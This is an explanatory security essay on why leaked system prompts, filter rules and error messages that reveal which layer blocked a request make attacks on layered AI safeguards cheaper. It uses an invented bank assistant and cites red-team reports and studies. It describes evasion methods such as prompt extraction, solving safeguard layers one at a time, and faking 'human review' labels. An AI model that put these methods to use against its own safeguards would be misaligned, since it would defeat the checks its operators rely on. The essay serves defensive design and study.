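# Why revealing a system's internal rules helps attackers, and what secrecy can protect

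## The layers that protect an AI system and what they reveal

Companies that offer an AI system to the public usually protect it with several defences at once. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, the company deploying it adds written instructions, filters screen what goes in and what comes out, and ordinary servers check what each user may do. Each of these is a *safeguard layer*, a separate defence that a request or an answer must pass. Every layer follows rules, which outsiders sometimes learn. Disclosing a rule rarely does harm by itself, but it makes later attacks easier. For example, an attacker who knows what a bank's filter looks for has less to guess and wastes fewer attempts.

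Software security distinguished between two kinds of leaked information before chatbots existed. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, includes an entry on error messages that reveal too much. Some of the information they leak is valuable in itself, like a password, and some is useful only for mounting a more serious attack later. Leaking the rules of an AI system's safeguards mostly causes harm in the second way.

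### One request through the stack

This section uses an invented bank as its example. The bank's app includes an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text that produces its answers word by word. Customers can ask the assistant about their balance and tell it to make transfers. The bank limits these transfers to $2,000 a day and has written that limit into the assistant's instructions. A filter screens messages for attempts to access other people's accounts. The server that moves the money runs its own check, whatever text the model has produced.

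Suppose a customer types that she wants to send $2,500 to her landlord. The app first confirms her password and device, checks whether the bank has suspended her, and counts how many messages she has sent in the last minute. This layer checks identity and traffic without considering what the message means.

Her message then goes to the bank's filter, which is an input classifier. A *classifier* is a model trained to sort inputs or outputs into allowed and disallowed. This one receives her message, perhaps with the few before it, and labels it as one or the other. It has no access to her balance or to the answer the assistant would have given.

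If the filter passes the message, the bank's software hands it to the language model together with the *system prompt*, the instructions an operator gives a language model before the user's first message. The system prompt steers the model but can't inspect or block anything, though people often list it among the safeguards. The model reads it as text along with everything else, and it works only as far as the model complies. Trained refusals come from the model's developer, usually a different company from the bank, which has trained the model to decline certain requests, such as help with fraud. That tendency carries over into every product built on the model. At this point the model has the system prompt, the whole conversation and any documents that the software has fetched, but it has no way to verify claims, such as a customer's statement that she is a branch manager.

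Suppose the model goes along with the request. An output classifier then checks its draft answer and can catch problems that weren't apparent in the question, such as somebody else's account number. The transfer is handled separately. The model can't move money itself, so it sends the bank's server a structured order with the payer's account, the payee and the amount. The server checks the order against the identity from the login and the day's running total, finds that $2,500 exceeds the $2,000 limit, and rejects it. The conversation never reaches this permission check, so persuasive wording can't affect the result.

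Days later, staff or monitoring software review the logs. This is too late to stop an individual request, but the review covers many conversations and accounts, so it can detect patterns that a check on a single message cannot, such as the same odd question arriving from thirty customers in one night.

The stack is a composite, and many products have fewer layers or arrange them in another order. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security in the age of language models, proposes a similar stack: checks on the meaning of inputs, protection for the prompt, isolation of outputs, controls on what agents may do, and monitoring while the system runs. It also argues that failures in such systems often come from interactions between layers, so a weakness in the back end can harm a user who only uses the visible page.

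### Names, rules and passwords

Three kinds of detail can leak from a stack like this. A *control identifier* is a name, number or label that a system uses for one of its own rules, filters, categories, tools or roles. The bank's filter might record a blocked message under the label OTHER_PARTY_3. A *rule set* is the written or coded criteria that a safeguard layer uses to decide what to allow, block or report. The rule behind that label could be "block any request for the balance, address or payments of a person other than the logged-in customer, unless the two share an account". The third kind is the *system prompt*, which for the bank might begin: "You are the bank's assistant. Help customers with balances and transfers. Do not arrange more than $2,000 of transfers a day." The categories overlap because a system prompt can contain both rules and identifiers, so an attacker who finds it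 can get all three kinds of detail at once.

A credential, such as a password, an access token or an API key (a string that one program presents to another to prove it may connect), gives direct access to whoever holds it. Unlike the label OTHER_PARTY_3, the password to the bank's customer database lets an attacker open the database. Developers sometimes store both kinds of information in the same place. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a scenario in which a system prompt containing the credentials for a tool that the model uses leaks, and an attacker uses those credentials for other purposes. The entry is part of the 2025 list of the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), an open community that publishes widely used lists of security risks.

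A careless design can also let a label that was never meant to prove identity work as a password. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, describes an imaginary support chatbot whose prompt sends customers with a certain tier label to a premium agent and everyone else to a standard one. An attacker who extracts the prompt learns the label and can pose as a high-tier customer if the system accepts the label without checking who is asking.

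### How the details get out

The plainest way to reveal a rule is to publish it. The bank may print its daily limit in its terms and conditions because customers need to know it, and a developer may publish the policy behind its refusals for much the same reason.

Details also leak by accident, as when an employee pastes a configuration into a public support ticket or an app ships with its prompt in files that anyone can unpack. These leaks don't involve the model and can expose any layer, including those it has no contact with.

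An attacker extracts a system prompt by coaxing the model into repeating it, which is possible because the system prompt and the user's message both reach the model as text. Developers can train a model not to reveal its prompt, but OWASP notes that such training carries no guarantee. The attacker may also extract other *hidden context*, SecureFlag's term for everything the application gives the model but hides from the user, such as passages from policy documents and descriptions of the tools the model can call. A model can repeat only text that it has received or learned, so the assistant cannot recite the filter's rule set or the server's code if the bank keeps them out of the model's context and training data.

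Attackers can instead infer those layers from the system's behaviour. *Probing* means sending test requests to learn from the responses how a safeguard decides, and it requires no leak. Gal Meiri, who manages AI security research at the internet company Akamai, describes attackers who begin by asking an assistant what it can do, which tools it has and which requests it will refuse. Each question looks harmless, but together the answers reveal the assistant's capabilities and limits. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports a similar pattern in Akamai's research on more than 170 real assistants. An assistant may resist a direct request for sensitive information and still give away its tools and operational boundaries. Meiri doesn't say how many did so, and Akamai is about to sell a detector for such probing, so the report is best read as a practitioner's observation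 rather than a measurement.

Error messages are the oldest of the five routes. GCVE's *Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information*, a page in a public vulnerability database, reprints MITRE's advice that a message should not reveal how the error was detected, because attackers can use that detail to refine their attack. MITRE also warns against messages so cryptic that they confuse users. At the bank, "your transfer failed" is safe but useless to the customer. "This exceeds your daily limit of $2,000" discloses a rule that an honest customer needs to know. Outside the bank, "Blocked by OTHER_PARTY_3" helps only someone trying to get around the filter.

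### How much an attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows beforehand. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also classifies them by the attacker's goals and capabilities and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. The levels of attacker knowledge are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, terms Vassilev also uses in slides for NIST.

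A black-box attacker can send requests and read the responses but knows little else about the system. Any customer of the bank is in this position. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats*, which summarizes an earlier edition of the taxonomy, begins with the point that this access is enough for some attacks. A white-box attacker knows the system's internals, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine its output. For the bank, that could be an engineer on the project, or a stranger if the bank has built on a model whose weights anyone can download. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. They might have read the system prompt or have a list of the filter's categories, for example, but not have the weights or the server's code.

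Labelling a whole system black-box or white-box hides differences in what an attacker knows about each layer. An attacker may have the model's weights but know nothing about the bank's filter, or have the filter's rules but not know which model it protects. It therefore makes more sense to describe the attacker's knowledge layer by layer. Each disclosure moves the attacker some way from black-box towards white-box on one layer. An *informed attacker* is one who knows the design and rules of the defence and adapts to them.

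### OWASP's warning and its disclaimer

OWASP's 2025 entry is useful for seeing how practitioners think about these risks, partly because it seems to support two conflicting views. It lists four kinds of exposure.

A system prompt can reveal four kinds of information that help an attacker. The first is sensitive functionality, such as credentials, user tokens and details of the system's architecture. Even the type of database behind a tool can help, because the attacker then knows which form of database attack to try. The second is internal rules. OWASP's example is a bank chatbot whose prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan amount of $10,000 for each user. The third is filtering criteria, such as an instruction to answer with a fixed apology whenever a user asks about another user. The fourth is permissions and roles. A prompt might mention that administrators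 can modify user records, and an attacker would then know which role to target.

OWASP treats these as real exposures and says that information about internal decision-making should stay confidential. In one of its scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and code execution, then uses *prompt injection* to get past those instructions and run code on a remote machine. Prompt injection means feeding a model text that changes its behaviour in ways its operator did not intend.

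Yet OWASP says in the same entry that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It writes that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk". The risk lies in the flaws a leak exposes, such as an application that left authorisation to the language model or stored a password in the prompt. OWASP adds that attackers will almost certainly work out many of the restrictions just by using the system, so most of its remedies move secrets and enforcement out of the model's reach.

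In OWASP's bank example, knowing the $5,000 limit can't by itself let attackers exceed it, although that is what OWASP's claim means if taken literally. If a server adds up the day's transfers, it will reject the excess no matter who has read the prompt. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who has never seen the prompt might still talk the model into exceeding it. That weakness exists before any leak. The leak reveals that there is a limit and what it is, and hints, without proving, that the model may be the only thing enforcing it. This saves attackers effort and may decide whether anyone tries.

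The warning and the disclaimer can both be true, because the warning is about what an attacker gains and the disclaimer is about what a designer can rely on. The entry doesn't estimate how much the attacker's gain is worth, and a company would need that estimate to decide what to hide.

OWASP (2026) replaced the list in August 2026, and the new edition partly joins the two halves. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the new text, the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as well as the prompt. It describes exposure as an amplifier of other risks, because knowing a model's instructions makes prompt injection more targeted and knowing its tools gives an attacker more to aim at. Designers should assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context. Meiri writes that the risk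 has risen in prominence. Its scope has grown, but its rank fell from seventh to eighth. The rank is mostly opinion, since practitioners' votes carry three quarters of the weight and a record of real incidents carries the rest.

The new entry also includes a severity scale, from informational to critical. The invented bank's prompt, which contains a limit but no password, would rank near the informational end as long as the server check works. Without that check, it would rank higher, because the limit would hold only when the model followed the prompt.

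## How knowing a rule makes an attack cheaper

OWASP warns that leaked rules help attackers but doesn't estimate by how much. The usual explanation is that every attack costs something, and knowledge makes it cheaper. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. An attack costs tries, time and some risk of detection.
2. A rule set shows which tries are pointless.
3. The attacker didn't already know this and couldn't have learned it as cheaply in some other way.

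If all three hold, an attacker who reads the rules can skip the pointless tries, so disclosure lowers the cost of the attack.

Researchers often include the first premise in their assumptions about attackers. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), assumes an attacker who wants harmful content for as little effort as possible. How much effort that takes, and so how far the premise holds, depends on how the defender runs the service. Where anyone can open a free account and nobody reads the logs, a failed try takes a few seconds, and a script can make the attempts unattended. At the invented bank, every account belongs to a customer whose identity the bank has checked, so losing one is a setback for the attacker.

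The second premise holds if the rule an attacker reads is the rule the system applies. That is close to certain for a limit in the server's code. It is much less certain for a classifier, because a classifier trained on examples of a written rule follows that rule only roughly. An attacker who trusts the written version may skip a try that would have worked, or rely on a gap that the classifier covers. Knowing the mechanism itself helps an attacker more than knowing the written rule. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017), a study of malware hidden in documents, describes attackers who know what a detector measures and how it reaches its verdict, and use this to evade it with as few changes as possible.

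Leaking a rule helps attackers less when they could easily have guessed or discovered it. Anyone would guess that a bank's assistant won't read out a stranger's balance, so leaking that rule barely helps a thief. Attackers can also learn rules by probing the system, and where probing is easy and safe, a leak mostly saves them a few hours.

### Four kinds of help

Suppose a thief wants to use the bank's assistant to learn about a stranger's finances and has obtained the filter's rule on requests about other people.

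Most obviously, an attacker who knows a rule has fewer options to search. She won't ask for the address, or for the balance outright. Knowing even one rule out of fifty helps, because each rule she knows removes some attempts from her list.

She can also see what the rule omits. It covers balances, addresses and payments but not loans, and it has an exception for shared accounts, a condition she might try to fake. This is more useful than knowing only what won't work, because it suggests something that may work. But it is less reliable, because the bank may have another rule about loans. She can't conclude much from an omission until she has seen the whole rule set.

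A leaked configuration may also name the filter's supplier or the model behind the assistant, and she can then look up what other people have already found out about them. The label OTHER_PARTY_3 is of little use to her. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting software built on language models, states that technical documentation, or just knowing which model a system uses, may help an attacker study its common failures. This is one of the paper's assumptions about attackers, and the paper doesn't measure it.

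Finally, with enough detail she can build a private copy and test her messages on it, so the bank would see only the last one and none of the failures before it. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, prefer this kind of offline attack because the operator of a live system may notice someone testing it. Sometimes the defender supplies the copy, as Google did by running its filter for phishing pages inside the Chrome browser on users' own computers. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, fully recovered 84.8% of that filter's scoring rules and then altered 100 real phishing pages so that all of them passed.

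### Twenty routes, two gaps

To see how much knowing the rules can help an attacker, suppose there are 20 ways to try to get past a safeguard, and the rules block 18 of them but the other two work. Each failed try has a 20% chance of getting the attacker's account closed.

A blind attacker doesn't know which two routes are open, so she tries routes in random order without repeating any. If we ignore the closures, the two open routes divide the 18 closed ones into three groups: those before the first open route, those between the two, and those after the second. Each group has six routes on average, so she can expect to fail six times and succeed on the seventh try.

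Now add the closures. There are 190 ways to place two open routes in a sequence of 20, and in 20 − t of them the first open route comes at position t. The probability that her first success would come on try t is therefore (20 − t)/190. To get that far, her account must survive t − 1 failures, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of t − 1. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible values of t gives

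19/190 + (18/190 × 0.8) + (17/190 × 0.8²) + … + (1/190 × 0.8¹⁸) ≈ 0.396.

An attacker who hasn't read the rules succeeds before her account is closed about 40% of the time. An attacker who has read them and seen which two routes they leave out succeeds on her first try, without risking her account.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows, but in every row an attacker who knows the open routes succeeds at once.

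| Situation | Routes to search | Open routes | Chance of closure per failure | Average tries if never caught | Success before closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 40% |
| Defender closes one gap | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 25% |
| Leaky rules | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 84% |
| Leak of 10 covered routes | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 62% |
| Weak monitoring | 20 | 2 | 0.05 | 7 | 75% |
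| Strict monitoring | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 19% |

Secrecy helps most when a defender has few gaps and good monitoring. If half the routes are open, a blind attacker usually gets through anyway and has little to gain from a leak. Closing one of the two gaps lowers a blind attacker's chance of success from 40% to 25%, but it doesn't stop an informed attacker, who can use the remaining gap. A company that tests its safeguards only against people who don't know the rules could easily mistake that drop for general safety.

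This result depends most on the assumption that the attack ends when the account is closed. If the attacker can open a new account and continue down her list, she always succeeds eventually. She fails six times on average and loses an account on one failure in five, so she loses an average of 1.2 accounts per attack. If an account costs nothing, stealing the rules gains her little.

The example also exaggerates the advantage of knowing the rules. Real attackers who don't know them try the most likely routes first, which raises their chances without any leak. Attackers who do know them may find that the system doesn't behave as the written rules say, or that another layer stops a route the rules missed.

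### What companies say about informed testers

*Red teams*, testers authorised to attack a system so its weaknesses can be fixed, are the closest real-life equivalent of an informed attacker. On September 12, 2025, two AI developers described what they had given government red teams from America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks. The testers received details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, and content policies that listed prohibited requests and the criteria for judging them. Anthropic says this helped them concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". They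 could also see the classifiers' scores, which, unlike a plain refusal, show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Anthropic says the scores let testers refine their attacks. Their findings included a universal jailbreak (a single method that works for many different harmful requests) serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw.

UK AISI had similar help when it tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI had access to internal policy guidance, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It says the access made the testing more efficient and exposed some failures that would have been much harder for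 an outsider to find.

Both accounts come from companies that watched the attacks happen, and both fit the argument that knowing the rules makes an attack take less effort. But neither company describes an equally skilled team that attacked the same system without the documents, so nobody can say how many tries or weeks the documents saved. The testers also had other advantages. They were experts who worked with the companies' engineers for months, and both companies gave them models with safeguards removed. Anthropic says testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences, and this practice might explain a good part of their success. Both companies also had an interest in presenting the collaboration as productive. I think the two posts show only that inside information helps skilled testers, by an unknown amount.

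OpenAI had switched off account bans for its testers, so failed attempts couldn't get them banned as they could a real attacker. In the terms of the 20-route example, the testers' closure probability was zero. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack that beat the whole moderation system took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of flags. OpenAI expects that a real user who tried this would eventually have lost the account, but its post doesn't report a run with the bans switched on.

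### Experiments that varied the attacker's knowledge

In older experiments on malware and image classifiers, researchers gave simulated attackers different amounts of information about the same detector and counted how often they got past it. The companies' accounts lack this comparison. The classifiers are far simpler than a modern AI assistant, so the results are best treated as historical background.

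*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, dating from 2013) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors' *features*, the properties they measured, were counts of how often about 100 different keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords to a malicious file but not remove any. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector almost always got past a simple linear classifier after 5 to 10 additions.

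The researchers then tested a weaker attacker, who had neither the trained detector nor its training data. She still knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained her own copy on 100 sample files labelled by the real detector. She did only slightly worse. Keeping the detector's exact settings secret had protected the defender very little, at least against someone who knew which features it measured.

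Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a working online service that scores a file by the percentage of its 1,000 decision trees that classify the file as malicious. They started with 100 malicious files, nearly all of which scored 100%. Knowing only some of the features PDFrate uses, they lowered the median score to about 33%. When they also knew the training data and the exact algorithm, the median fell only slightly further, to about 28%.

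They conclude that knowledge of the features matters most. That may well be right, but their experiment can't show it, because the attacker knew many of the features in all four scenarios. They left out attackers without that knowledge because they knew of no good way to attack without it.

The study is more informative about how an attacker can test files on a private copy of the system before sending them. When the attacker trained the copy on substitute data, it gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%, so relying on the copy would have made her overconfident. With the original training data, the copy's 29% almost matched PDFrate's 28%, so she could closely estimate PDFrate's scores before sending any files.

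Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, tested how hiding features from an attacker affected attacks on a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The attacker had to alter an image so that the network misread it. With full knowledge, 80% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers cropped the images that the attacker could study, which hid 32% of the features, only 3% succeeded, although 67% of the same attacks appeared to work on the attacker's own copy of the network. Other gaps in knowledge also reduced the success rate, but by less. An attacker who knew 70% of the training images succeeded 18% of the time.

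More knowledge did not always help attackers. Those with 62% of the features hidden did slightly better (7%) than those with 32% hidden. In separate experiments, where attackers slipped crafted examples into the training data, those with more sample images of their own sometimes did worse than those with fewer. So knowing more only tends to make an attack easier, and a particular leak can be useless or even misleading.

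Biggio's weaker attacker remained almost as effective, while Suciu's lost nearly all effectiveness. The most likely reason is that Biggio's attacker still knew the features and had the real detector label her samples, whereas Suciu's prepared her attack on a faulty copy and could not correct it afterwards. Suciu and colleagues suggest feature secrecy as a promising defence, but their result doesn't show that it would work against an attacker who can keep querying the real system.

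It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI assistants. A filter that reads messages has few hidden features in this sense, because the attacker wrote the message and can see all of it. The nearest equivalents are signals she can't see or easily change, such as how the bank weighs her account history.

Recent work on language models often sorts attacks by how much access they need, but this doesn't measure how much knowledge of the system helps an attacker. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for example, uses one attack that needs only the model's answers, another that also uses the probabilities the model assigns to words, and a third that has full access to the model. If the third did better than the first, the reason could be the extra knowledge or a better attack method. A clean test would give the same attackers the same tools and budget,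 and vary only whether they had read the rules.

### Rules that work better when people know them

One objection to the argument that knowing a rule makes an attack easier is that some rules protect a system better when everyone knows about them. Penalties are the clearest example, since a bank's policy of closing accounts for fraud can't deter a customer who has never heard of it.

A limit enforced on the server, like the bank's $2,000 a day, is another. Publishing the limit shows thieves which tries will fail, as the second premise says, but here all of them will. If none of the 20 routes in the example were open, a blind attacker would make about five tries before losing her account, and an informed one would make none. The informed attacker would avoid wasted effort but gain nothing else from the bank, and the bank would have fewer alerts to handle.

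Revealing a defence that only looks strong may deter attackers for a while, but not once one of them checks it. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that they at first thought were useless because of the product's other protections. When they looked again, they found a way to exploit them.

Knowing what triggers a review can help an attacker more than knowing a fixed limit. Suppose a bank has a $2,000 transfer limit and its staff review every transfer above $1,500. A thief who knows both numbers still can't exceed the limit, but can avoid the review by sending $1,499. The bank can safely tell customers that it watches for fraud and closes accounts, without telling them what triggers a review.

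Publishing a rule that reveals an open route can cancel the effect of a published penalty. In the original example, an attacker who doesn't know the rule and keeps trying until she succeeds or gets caught has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of losing her account. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about one and a half times what she would lose. An attacker who knows the rule goes straight to an open route without risking the penalty, so almost any prize makes the attack worthwhile.

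## Why details of one layer help against the others

The thief in the 20-route example had to beat one safeguard, but an attack on the bank has to get through several. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of the chances of getting through each one, which shrinks quickly as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together only once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten still fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing.

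Dung and Mai write about training and designing safe AI, but the arithmetic applies to any stack of safeguards. Multiplying the chances makes sense only if an attacker has to beat every layer in the same try and the layers don't tend to miss the same requests. Leaked details can let her beat the layers one at a time, and can also show her what they all miss.

### Solving the layers one at a time

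A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who can only find out whether the whole number is right may have to try them all. If the lock is faulty and clicks when a wheel reaches the right digit, she can turn each wheel until it clicks and then move on to the next. Each wheel takes at most ten tries, so she needs at most 40. Because she can solve each wheel separately, the tries add (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) instead of multiplying (10 × 10 × 10 × 10).

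*Layer attribution*, information about which layer blocked a request, lets an attacker work on a stack of safeguards one layer at a time. Suppose there are three independent layers and each lets through one candidate message in 50. Only one candidate in 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 passes all three, so an attacker who sees only a refusal needs 125,000 tries on average. If she can see which layer blocked each try, she can work on the first layer until something passes, which takes 50 tries on average, then keep what worked and move on to the next layer, for a total of about 150 tries.

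Even partial attribution saves her many tries. If she recognises the first layer's refusals but can't tell the other two layers' refusals apart, she needs 50 tries for the first layer and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the other two, or 2,550 in all.

In the 20-route example, the attacker lost her account on one failure in five. At that rate, she would lose about 25,000 accounts in 125,000 tries, and about 30 in 150 tries. A criminal gang might manage to open 30 accounts at a bank that checks identities, but hardly 25,000.

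The bank reveals which layer blocked a message if its filter's refusals carry the label OTHER_PARTY_3, or if the filter always sends the same stock apology while the assistant declines in its own words. A leaked rule set can also reveal this, even when all refusals look alike. If the thief has read the filter's rules and her blocked message breaks none of them, another layer probably blocked it.

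This shortcut works only if the attacker can find something that gets past one layer without having solved the others, and if her solutions still work when she combines them. A lock meets both conditions, since turning one wheel doesn't move the rest. Messages often don't meet both, because wording that gets past the bank's filter may be so roundabout that the assistant misunderstands it, and making it clearer may set off the filter again. If only one set of solutions in ten worked in combination, and the attacker had to start afresh each time, she would need about 1,500 tries, ten times as many as before but still far fewer than 125,000.

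The protection from this interference varies by system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that very few messages may get past every layer at once, even if each layer is easy to beat separately. But they found no such protection when they attacked six safeguards around an older open model. They estimated that the six together would let through 47% of harmful requests, based on how many got past every layer in separate tests, but the assembled stack let through 57%. The model had little safety training and complied with about 74% of the attacks without any safeguards, so these percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products.

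In *STACK* (2026), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and at UK AISI attacked a layered safeguard pipeline they had built. They report that the attacks succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests when the attacker had access to the pipeline, and on 33% without it.

Attribution is useless against a layer that nothing can pass, such as the server's check on the daily limit.

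### Layers that miss the same things

Suppose the bank's compliance team writes one policy on customer privacy. Developers turn it into the filter's rules and paste a summary into the system prompt, and the staff who review the logs use the policy as their checklist. If the policy leaves out loans, all three layers probably leave them out too.

The thief who noticed that the filter's rules don't mention loans couldn't be sure that no other layer covered them. She can be much more confident if she knows that the layers' rules share a source. Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of omitting a given topic. If separate teams wrote the rules independently and one layer omits loans, the chance that the other two also omit them is only 1%. If all three layers copied the same policy, that chance is close to 100%, so she can infer the other layers' gaps from the rules of one.

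Even a weak tendency to fail together can do a lot of damage. For two layers that check the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the chance that both let it through as

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each layer lets it through, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Independent layers have a correlation of 0, and layers that always fail together have a correlation of 1. If each layer lets through one request in 50 and ρ is 0, both let through one in 2,500. If ρ is 0.3, P is 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0196 ≈ 0.0063, or about one in 160. Nearly 16 times as many requests get through.

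Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect in safeguards for AI agents, which act through software tools and can do things like delete a database. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should stop. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Yang also paired one of the judges with a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

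Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while the rules and one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. This suggests that a company gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another model, although there were too few joint misses for Yang to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently.

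A layer can also improve without helping the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. A company that scored each layer separately would have counted this as progress.

Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the safeguards. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. She then only has to get past the judge. If her rewording doesn't affect the judge, it misses 10.5% of her attempts, about eight times the 1.3% that the list and judge together missed without an attacker. Disclosing one layer's rules removes that layer from the multiplication of miss rates, even if the other layer stays completely secret.

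These correlations may arise because some requests are difficult for every safeguard, even without a shared policy. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that 71% of the association among six of their safeguards came from how readily the unprotected model complied with each request. For a second model with stronger safety training, the figure was 34%. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on how it is measured.

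*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a related experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

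There is good evidence that AI safeguards tend to fail together, but much weaker evidence about why. None of these experiments compared layers built from one policy with layers built from separate ones. The cause matters for disclosure because anyone who reads a shared policy can see the overlap it causes. If the overlap instead comes from requests that are hard for every layer, a leaked rule set may not reveal it, and the attacker has to find those requests by trial and error.

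### Labels that pass for proof

Layers also pass information to each other. The bank's fraud team might hold a suspicious message, read it and release it with the note "checked by branch staff" so that the filter won't stop it again. If the note sits in the same text as the message, the filter can't distinguish the fraud team's note from one the customer typed, so anyone who learns the wording can fake it. The tier label in SecureFlag's imaginary support chatbot had the same flaw.

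Government testers found that false claims of human review could get past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, a weakness the company has since patched.

A false label can do more damage than a gap in one layer's rules, because several layers may skip their checks when they receive it. If all three layers in the earlier example accepted the same label, an attacker who knew the label could get past them in one try instead of 125,000.

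Keeping the label secret helps only if it is hard to guess. Few outsiders would guess OTHER_PARTY_3, but many would think to claim that somebody had already approved their request. The bank would do better to record the approval in a database that only the fraud team's software can write to. A customer who knew the exact wording of the note would then gain nothing by typing it.

### Work that one layer leaves to another

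A layer's rules often show what it leaves for other layers to check. The documentation for the bank's filter could safely include the line "Transfer limits: not checked here, see server", but "Questions about loans: the assistant declines these" would help the thief. It would tell her that the filter won't stop a question about a stranger's loan, so she can put all her effort into persuading the assistant. Although the bank has several layers, perhaps only the assistant protects that information.

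Sometimes no layer covers a topic. The team that runs the filter may assume that the assistant handles loans, while the team that writes the system prompt assumes that the filter does. Each set of rules looks reasonable by itself, but an attacker who has read both may notice the gap before either team does, since neither team has much reason to read the other's rules.

The number of layers can therefore be a poor guide to how many protect against a given attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of their seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. One of them, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, blocked 786. Two others blocked 7 and 30, and another two blocked none. The remaining two change how the model produces its answer. One lowered the share of prompts that got a harmful answer from 74% to 71%, and the other lowered it to 57%.

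An attacker who knew these results would ignore most of the stack and concentrate on the classifier. The classifier was also less reliable than it first appeared, since it let through 3% of harmful requests under the researchers' main attack but 19% under a different kind of attack with a much smaller budget.

Yang's list of rules shows how uneven a single layer can be. It missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the three collections, one of which its developers had used to tune it. It missed 53% in the third, which covered areas the default rules didn't target, such as cloud accounts and databases. The developers would need a test to measure that rate, but anyone with a copy of the rules could see roughly where the list was weak.

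### What error messages gave away before AI

Layer attribution was a problem for login pages long before chatbots had filters. A login page that shows "invalid password" confirms that the username exists. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 possible usernames and 1,000 possible passwords, and one pair opens an account. If the page shows only that the login failed, she may have to try a million pairs. If it shows which half was wrong, she can find the username first and then the password, in at most 2,000 tries. MITRE's *CWE-209*, the catalogue entry on revealing error messages, warns against inconsistent replies because they can show an attacker whether an account exists.

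Serge Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that a revealing error can defeat encryption without breaking the cipher. Many systems added filler, called padding, to bring a message up to a fixed length before encrypting it. After decrypting the message, the receiver checked that the padding had the right format. If the receiver's reply reveals whether this check passed, an attacker without the key can send altered messages and use the yes-or-no answers to work out the original a byte at a time. Cryptographers call a receiver that gives these answers a *padding oracle*.

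As with the lock, working out one part at a time saves tries, but here it saves far more. An eight-byte block has 256⁸ possible values, about 18 billion billion. Working out one byte takes 128 tries on average, so working out all eight takes an average of 1,024.

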